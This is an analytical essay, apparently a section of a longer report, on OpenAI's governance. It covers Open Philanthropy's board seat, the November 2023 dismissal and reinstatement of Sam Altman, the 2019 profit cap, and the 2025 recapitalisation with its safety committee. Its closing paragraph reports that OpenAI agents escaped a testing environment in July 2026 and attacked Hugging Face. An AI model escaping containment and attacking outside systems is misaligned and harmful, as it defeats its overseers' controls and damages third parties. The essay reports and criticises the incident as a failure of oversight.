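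Open Philanthropy probably had no lasting right to fill a seat on the board. It described no right of appointment when it announced the grant, and Karnofsky later spoke of a seat "for a few years". He stayed about eighteen months after the grant's three years were up, but the other directors may have been content to keep him. If so, Toner joined because the board accepted her, and Open Philanthropy could neither recall her nor name her successor.

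### The case for a permanent seat

Toner lost her seat in November 2023, when Altman returned days after she and three other directors had dismissed him. Some critics in the AI safety community have since argued that the real mistake was not making the seat permanent. In their view, $30 million would have been a bargain for a permanent seat on the board of what became one of the world's most powerful AI companies, whether or not it was a good price in 2017.

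OpenAI could have used its governing documents to give Open Philanthropy the right to appoint one director, and to bar any change to that right without Open Philanthropy's consent. Even if the other directors could outvote the appointee, the seat would have been valuable, because the appointee would have kept access to board papers through every later crisis and could have resigned in protest if OpenAI abandoned its safety commitments.

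Open Philanthropy probably could not have got a lasting right to appoint an OpenAI director. If Altman really was relaxed about whether the funder joined, Open Philanthropy had little to bargain with, and a lasting right is a lot to ask for three years' funding. The right would in any case have become awkward from 2021, when Anthropic became a competitor, because Open Philanthropy's chief was married to one of Anthropic's leaders. In 2023 Loeber objected to two directors' close ties to organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, partly because of Open Philanthropy's link to Anthropic, even though those ties were informal. OpenAI would have had a defensible reason to demand that Open Philanthropy give up a formal right.

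The usual reply to the critics, that a single vote could never have decided much, is fair for most of Karnofsky's tenure but not for the later period. An eight-member board that included Altman and two of his senior colleagues would seldom have split so evenly that one outsider could tip it. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six, so a majority needed four votes. Exactly four directors acted against Altman, and without Toner they would not have had a majority. One vote can be decisive on a small, divided board, but its holder cannot stop the others from diluting it by adding directors. To prevent that, Open Philanthropy would have needed a say over the size of the board or over a majority of its seats, and there is no sign that it asked for either.

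A more realistic improvement would have been to nominate a director with no family or household ties to OpenAI's staff. Open Philanthropy knew about Karnofsky's engagement in 2017 and disclosed it. A director without such ties would not have had to leave when members of the staff founded a competitor, but would have lacked some of the trust and easy access that Karnofsky's friendships gave him.

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, one of the housemates Karnofsky named in the 2017 disclosure, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. The announcement doesn't mention a grant or any funder with a claim to his seat.

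## Nonprofit control of OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky and Toner each had one vote on OpenAI's board. The board had far more power than any one member, because it ran the charity that controlled OpenAI's business, and no investor could remove a director. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

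### Who chose a nonprofit

The idea seems to have come from Altman. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran. In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and that the staff receive pay like a start-up's. Altman thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

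*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a November 2015 proposal to Musk, who became the largest early donor, that the bylaws should require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI, which published his reply during their legal dispute, says it "felt a nonprofit was the right path at the time".

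Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. At the 2026 trial, he testified that he had not been against a small for-profit that funded the nonprofit, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog" (Robertson, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, testified that he knew of no promise by Altman to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

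Musk cared about governance. He told Altman in 2015 that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, and he may well have relied on OpenAI being a charity when he donated. But the emails show a founder proposing the nonprofit and Musk, the main donor, questioning it, so nonprofit control counts as a term the founders offered.

The founders also had a reason to keep nonprofit control that had little to do with investors. When they discussed a for-profit structure in 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, refused to let Musk or anyone else control OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and later an OpenAI director, complained in an email that they were "holding firm on it".

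### The chain of control

In March 2019 OpenAI, a charity, set up a for-profit limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, and limited partners put in money without running the business. OpenAI's investors and employees were limited partners. The charity owned the general partner, OpenAI GP LLC, and controlled the partnership through it. OpenAI GP LLC also managed an operating company that OpenAI created, in which Microsoft held a minority stake (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*).

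The charity did not need a majority stake for any of this. Aprill and colleagues infer from its tax return that its ownership interest was 50% or less.

OpenAI (2019) also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts.

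OpenAI had disclosed this to its investors. They accepted a cap on their returns and signed paperwork that began with a notice in a large purple box. The notice stated that the partnership existed to advance the charity's mission, that this duty took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the partnership might never make one. The operating company's agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed.

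The charity's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without notice or a meeting. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology would end. *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis, called the board "answerable only to itself", though a state attorney general could still take it to court.

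### What the directors say they did not know

A board that meets occasionally depends on its chief executive for information. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified at the 2026 trial that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investor pressure, but that it worked only if the leadership kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). By 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

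The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner testified she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of warning. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis at the trial, but she had sent Altman a supportive message after his dismissal.

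Toner had also alleged in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Zilis described a further conflict of interest. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, a nuclear energy company without an official product, and she had been worried by a possible deal between Helion and OpenAI.

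Much of the directors' evidence came from inside the company. Toner testified that Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, started the process by telling her of serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied documents. Murati later testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

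Under cross-examination, Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The directors' investigation was also thin. Sutskever suggested in his memo that they might want to talk to several other executives, but in his deposition he did not know whether anyone had. He said the affair had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

### Five days in November 2023

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence, dates the vote to Thursday 16 November. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, acted against Altman. Brockman, the chairman, was not involved.

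Altman learned of his dismissal at about noon on Friday, in a video call minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same afternoon, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

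Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know about the dismissal beforehand. He testified that somebody on the board should have contacted him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner, and called the episode "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). He asked the directors for their specific reasons but could not get clear answers. Meanwhile, McCauley and her colleagues were hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

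By Saturday several investors were trying to bring Altman back. One was Thrive Capital, which was due to lead a purchase of existing shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, then missed the deadline.

That weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever testified that Anthropic was initially excited. He was very unhappy about the idea himself, and said Toner had suggested it. Marketing AI Institute noted that Toner publicly disputed his account. In her own testimony, she described the merger as one of several difficult options at a time when the whole executive team was threatening to resign. The talks soon failed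 because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles.

In 2019 OpenAI had said that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if investors received nothing. The directors were now considering such a merger, but with a rival whose leaders had left OpenAI after reportedly trying to have Altman removed, which was unlikely to reassure his staff.

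On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati now wanted him back, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video service Twitch. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could take them and potentially much of OpenAI's staff. The same day, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The usual count is 745 signatures from 770 employees, or 97%. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) gives 91% of 770, or about 700 people, and the summary of Murati's evidence gives more than 750. The counts probably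 differ because employees were still signing during the day. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday night, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Thrive's share purchase went ahead after he returned.

### The new board and the outside review

As concessions for his return, Altman accepted an outside investigation into his conduct, and he and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats. D'Angelo remained a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board.

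The old board was legally responsible for every step. According to California Insider, Altman pointed out at the trial that the outgoing directors technically fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. The directors gave up their power themselves, since investors and staff had no way to override them and nobody could have taken that power from them by a vote.

Altman had some influence over the choice of new directors. The jury saw messages in which he and Nadella discussed possible candidates. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as the ones they replaced. Aprill and colleagues presumed that Taylor and Summers were friendlier to Altman than the directors who had left.

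The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's summary added that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that it had dismissed him because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined at the same time.

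Although Altman returned to the board, the review did not fully vindicate him, because a board can be right to dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to by the executive's conduct. OpenAI did not release a written report, so outsiders cannot check which of the directors' allegations the lawyers accepted. Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair, because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened.

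### Whether safety was the reason

The participants mostly do not describe the dismissal as an attempt to slow down a dangerous company, though people who feared AI risk often took it that way, as did some of their critics. Toner wrote soon afterwards that the decision was about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company", and denied that it was motivated by a desire to slow OpenAI's work. At the trial she cited a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour, with no single decisive event. Sutskever testified that he raised his concerns because he feared that OpenAI could be "destroyed", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*.

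Press reports at the time linked the dismissal to Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning that had supposedly alarmed some staff. Neither the board's statement nor Toner's account of how the dismissal began depends on that link.

Safety did matter to the dispute in other ways. The New York Times reported that some directors wanted to balance expansion with safety and thought Altman was too focused on expansion. He had also clashed with Toner over a report she co-wrote, which said that the release of ChatGPT had led competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews. Some of the information the directors say they lacked concerned safety. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

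The fairest description is that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that trust mattered to them partly because of safety. If a chief executive misinforms the board about a safety review, the board cannot decide whether a release is safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turns out to be harmless. Musk's side paid him at least $300,000, and he answered questions that assumed its version of the facts, but the principle does not depend on the payment or on that version being true.

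The events of November 2023 tested whether the nonprofit's board could remove a founder. They are weaker evidence about whether the board could have stopped a particular model or turned down a contract, because it did not try to do either.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The charity could dismiss Altman but not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI's value lay largely in a few hundred people who knew how to build its models, and they had plenty of other potential employers in California. Microsoft made leaving easier by offering to let them continue the same work together there. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep it away from Google and Musk.

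Microsoft could make that offer because it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held licences to its technology. Nadella had told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis took the remark to mean complete control, and found it terrifying. Nadella testified that he meant the technology and Microsoft's ability to carry on if OpenAI imploded. Even this milder interpretation is bad for the charity, because a partner that can continue without the board has little reason to accept its decisions.

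So the directors had only poor options. If they had refused to give in, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft and continued developing the same technology in a company where the charity had no vote. The charity would have kept a legal right to govern whatever remained. By giving in, they at least preserved nonprofit control for a board that might use it later. The purple box entitled them to sacrifice profits for the mission, but it isn't clear that the collapse of OpenAI would have served the mission.

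Equity gave employees another reason to want Altman back. An engineer who expected to sell a few million dollars' worth of shares to Thrive would have seen the sale become less likely when Altman left and more likely if he returned. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not had a financial interest in selling their shares. The 2019 partnership limited financial stakes on the board but gave them to the whole staff. Sutskever, who changed sides, was the only employee among the four directors who dismissed Altman. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he put the value of his holding at about $7 billion that year.

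Money may not have been the main motive. Sutskever seems to have feared that OpenAI would fall apart, and many employees admired Altman or wanted the chaos to end. Toner alleged that some feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and refusing to sign the letter would have been uncomfortable once most of their colleagues had signed. The signatories never had to carry out their threat to leave for Microsoft, so it is impossible to know how many would have gone.

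The directors made all this worse by explaining themselves badly. "Not consistently candid" is a serious charge, but staff could not judge it without an example. The board could have mentioned ChatGPT or the start-up fund on the first day, but Toner did not do so until the following year. The directors may have worried about a lawsuit or about exposing the executives who had supplied evidence. Whatever the reason, employees heard almost nothing to counter Altman's version of events over the weekend when they were making up their minds.

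### The structure or the directors

Most of the people who had to deal with the board, including Nadella and Murati, blame its conduct. Murati's criticism is harder for the directors to dismiss because she had provided some of their evidence. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". A more careful board could have commissioned an investigation first, told Microsoft shortly before the announcement, and secured a permanent successor. It would also have found out whether Murati would support the decision in public. She privately supported Altman's removal while in contact with him about his return.

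Feldman and colleagues blame OpenAI's structure and infer that its public mission was incompatible with its pursuit of profit. That overstates what the events of November 2023 show, since the dispute was largely about Altman's honesty. Aprill and colleagues make a narrower criticism. They think the directors were acting responsibly if they were judging whether Altman was advancing the charity's purposes, but that he had gained so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board". Altman partly agrees. He said in a podcast interview that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

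The directors' mistakes probably decided the outcome in those five days. If they had published evidence and chosen a successor whom the staff respected, they might have kept enough people to survive. But McCauley's account suggests that Murati lost her nerve after the employees revolted, so even a well-chosen successor might have given in. An ordinary board that dismisses a popular chief executive can usually count on money and patience from some large shareholders. OpenAI's board had made itself independent of its investors, and it had no allies with money, computers or staff when it needed them.

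A board in this position has little room for error, and mistakes are hard to prevent. The charity could have had stronger control if it had held its own reserves, or a contract for computing power that did not depend on Microsoft's goodwill. Investors, however, reportedly objected to nonprofit control after the crisis, and in 2024 OpenAI began planning to remove it.

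## OpenAI's profit cap and the 2025 recapitalisation that removed it

The plan threatened nonprofit control and the profit cap, the two terms that had set OpenAI's business apart from an ordinary start-up. Nonprofit control survived in a narrower form, largely because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on it. They did not insist on the profit cap, which was removed in the recapitalisation that OpenAI completed in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and ordinary shares replaced the capped interests of investors and staff.

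### How the cap worked

When OpenAI set up its for-profit partnership in 2019, it negotiated a cap with each investor in advance. Suppose someone invests an amount I with a cap of k times, and the investment would bring in proceeds of P if there were no cap. Then:

- the investor receives min(P, kI)
- the nonprofit receives the rest, which is P − kI if P is above the cap and nothing otherwise

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. These investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation.

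| Proceeds from a $10 million investment | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

TechCrunch used the same $10 million example in 2019 and reported that some people worried OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. Very few investments return a hundred times the money, so the cap looked generous. OpenAI had already said that the multiple matched the risks, and that a successful lab would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff.

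Later investors had other caps. OpenAI expected the multiples to fall as it made progress, and Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the 100-times round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Altman was saying that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI has not published each investor's cap.

The forum post also discusses a report that the cap could grow by 20% a year from 2025. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The Information and The Economist both carried it, but The Economist may have relied on The Information, and OpenAI has not acknowledged the change.

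If the cap was set to rise by 20% a year, that made a large difference. Compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 619 times after ten years and 3,834 times after twenty. The investor with $10 million could then receive up to $6.2 billion or $38.3 billion, and the nonprofit would get nothing from any of the outcomes in the table. If the annual increase was 20% of the original cap, the cap would reach 300 times after ten years and 500 times after twenty. The nonprofit would then receive $2 billion of the $5 billion after ten years, and nothing after twenty.

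With compound growth, an investment already at its cap in 2025 would benefit the nonprofit only if it kept growing by more than 20% a year. Few large companies manage that for long. After the change, OpenAI could still have said it had a profit cap, but the nonprofit would have received money only after a couple of decades of extraordinary growth or a very sudden success.

### When the cap would have mattered

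An investor whose returns are capped at 100 times the investment reaches the cap when the company is worth 100 times its value at the time of investment, or more if later share sales have reduced the investor's stake. Suppose the first investors bought in at a valuation of $3 billion. They would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, or $600 billion if later sales had halved their stake. The recapitalisation valued OpenAI at about $500 billion.

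Investors with lower multiples could have reached their caps just as soon. Someone who bought in early 2024, when OpenAI was worth about $86 billion, and accepted a cap of nine times their investment would have reached it at a valuation of $774 billion, if later share sales had not diluted their stake. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by March 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, and reportedly $1.25 trillion that November. These are paper values, and OpenAI had not paid out anything close to them. But a buyer will not pay much for a claim that has almost reached its maximum, so the cap would have limited the resale value of investors' stakes long before OpenAI paid them any profits.

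The cap was probably within reach for some investors when OpenAI removed it. In 2019 a hundredfold return was a remote possibility, so investors gave up little by agreeing to the cap. By 2025 it might have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the charity.

The profit cap had less effect on OpenAI's conduct. Investors had no vote, so weakening their profit motive would have changed few decisions directly. However, OpenAI also capped the returns of employees, who did have influence, as the crisis of November 2023 had shown. The cap limited only financial returns, so it did not restrain investors who had other motives. Fortune (2024) suggested that technology companies considering an investment probably cared less about near-term returns than about staying close to OpenAI and its technology.

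### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 Altman told staff that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year. OpenAI first confirmed the plan publicly on 27 December, Fortune (2024) reported. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. It would own shares in the PBC, reportedly worth about $30 billion, but would not control it.

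The most detailed objections came from Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organisers included lawyers from two advocacy groups and Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. In April 2025 it published an open letter to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the December plan would have let directors weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, when the mission had previously come first. The plan would also have ended the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Because the attorneys general supervise charities, they would have lost their authority over OpenAI's business once a charity no longer controlled it.

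OpenAI's leaders had their own reason to keep some nonprofit control. In February 2025, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, according to a Financial Times report cited in Not For Private Gain. A charity that appoints every director can block a takeover that managers oppose, as well as protect the public from the company.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings has an interest in claiming influence, but *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*, by Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, also describes the reversal as a way to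 avoid a long conflict with Delaware. Investors were pressing OpenAI to do the opposite, so the officials' objections are the most likely explanation.

OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation removed the profit cap. In a letter to staff quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". His reasoning seems to be that competition between several labs would stop any one of them from earning the enormous profits the cap was meant to capture. But removing the caps was valuable only because investors might exceed them.

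A more practical argument for the change was that the old claims on OpenAI's profits were hard to price and hard to sell to the public on a stock exchange. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) describes employees, venture funds and Microsoft as each having claims to different parts of the company's future profits. With ordinary shares, every holder of the same class has the same claim per share. This is a good reason to simplify the structure, but it does not settle how much the charity should have received for giving up its claim.

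### What the nonprofit gave up and received

The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit was now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company OpenAI Group PBC.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stake | About 2%, according to a 2023 press report | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Profits above investors' caps | All of them | None, but a warrant for further shares |
| Control of the business | Management through the general partner | Appoints the company's directors, with vetoes over some major changes |
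| Safety decisions | Covered by its general control | A committee can require precautions or halt a release |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No separate right |

Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, for illustration, that all the caps together came to $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, the old claim on excess profits would pay the Foundation nothing, while a 26% stake would give it $208 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the old claim would pay about $4 trillion and the new stake $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant brought. The old claim and the new stake would pay the same amount if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation therefore did better in moderate outcomes but gave up most of its claim in the extreme outcome the cap was designed for.

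The reported 20% growth could reverse this conclusion. After ten years, caps of $1 trillion would have grown to $6.2 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received nothing from a company worth $5 trillion. Trading the claim for shares would then have been wise. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and California agreed on condition that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without knowing the caps. Not For Private Gain called it unlikely that the stake and warrant together matched the value of what the nonprofit had given up, but said that confirming this would require the same figures.

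The warrant entitles the Foundation to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The price would have to grow about 16.6% a year, and OpenAI would then be worth $5 trillion if the number of shares did not change. Not For Private Gain objects that the deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution. This is a fair criticism, although the old arrangement also rewarded the charity for enormous profits, but without a deadline. If a safety delay pushed the tenfold rise from the fifteenth year to the sixteenth, the Foundation would lose its extra shares. Under the profit cap it would only have had to wait, unless the cap was growing in the meantime.

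New share sales can also reduce the Foundation's 26% stake. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the round alone would have cut the stake to about 22%, unless the Foundation bought shares or had some protection against dilution.

### The Foundation's power over directors

The Foundation's main control right comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Class N works like the trust's special share in the Lantern example. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares, and it can also remove directors. Without the Foundation's written approval, the company cannot change its mission, sell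 itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create shares that vote on directors. Ordinary fundraising therefore cannot take away the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

Other shareholders have a partial override. A two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. With a 22% stake, around 86% would. Shareholders could not choose the replacements, so if they removed three members of a nine-member board, three similar people could take their seats. The threat of removal may still make directors cautious.

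The Foundation's own board is a more serious weakness. It may give up the Class N shares, and need only give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general has no veto under this notice requirement, but can use the time to prepare a legal challenge with experts paid for by the Foundation.

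In October 2025 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That is too strong, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023. But unlike that board, which was trying to supervise somebody else, the new directors mostly appoint and supervise themselves.

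Not For Private Gain argues that if a majority are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. That would bring back the takeover defence that OpenAI reportedly considered in February 2025, with a charitable purpose attached.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The two officials could influence the deal because the law makes them responsible for protecting charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. If OpenAI had gone ahead over their objections, it would probably have had to fight them in court while trying to reassure investors. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that, in return for OpenAI's promises, his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

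OpenAI's promise about safety matters is stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance interests. When OpenAI's directors decide "safety and security issues", they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If a security flaw would delay a product and cost $5 billion in sales, an ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's directors could not.

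The directors must first recognise the question as one of safety. The California agreement applies the duty to everything the Safety and Security Committee does and to the company board's decisions on the same matters, but does not define its scope much further. Not For Private Gain criticises the agreement for not expressly covering lobbying, for example. A board under commercial pressure could describe a risky launch as a product decision, and outsiders would have trouble showing otherwise.

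The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. It oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, in both development and deployment. It can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The agreement also required a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. This right extends beyond finished products, since the committee may examine how OpenAI trains and tests a model before anyone proposes to sell it.

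The committee's authority comes partly from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not released when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment. The agreement also sets no staffing level for the committee. Without staff, part-time directors would depend on the people they oversee for information, as the old board did.

The conditions on separating the boards were modest. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, though he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, one more Foundation director had to sit only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides which directors qualify.

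OpenAI also agreed to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission and to keep its charter in force as a statement of principles. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. That promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain doubts that it is legally binding. Bonta also obtained a more traditional concession, OpenAI's agreement to stay in California, which he mentioned in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

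Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a court in San Francisco decides any dispute. As far as anyone knows, no outsider could enforce DeepMind's contract with Google. OpenAI, by contrast, has made its promises to a state official who does not depend on it for money or a job. But that official has to persuade a judge to enforce them, and may lose interest or leave office.

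### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI met the condition on separate directors about six weeks before the deadline. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, and he and Kolter are the only two of its eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The Californian text refers to a "current" director, which could have meant someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version requires only two separate directors within a year, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano meets the requirement.

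Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment research, was a substantive choice, since he takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously and sits on the committee that can halt a release. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI. But he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority on the eleven-member board, and those would have to come from colleagues who also have duties to the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical audit published a year after the agreement, judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who became directors in July 2026, joined both boards.

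The same audit raises doubts about the independence of some directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement. Neither fact proves that a director acted improperly. But the independence condition excludes relationships that could compromise a director's judgement, and the company's board decides whether its own members have any.

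*OpenAI Report Card* is less reliable on the Safety and Security Committee. It says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. The signed text contains no such requirement, though one would have been sensible.

There is no public sign that the committee has used its power to stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. She spoke of the company's "extremely high bar" and did not mention the committee. Executives may still have acted partly because they expected the committee to object.

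The committee's record on overseeing model development looks worse. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right, the committee either did not know how weak the controls were or did not get them fixed in time.

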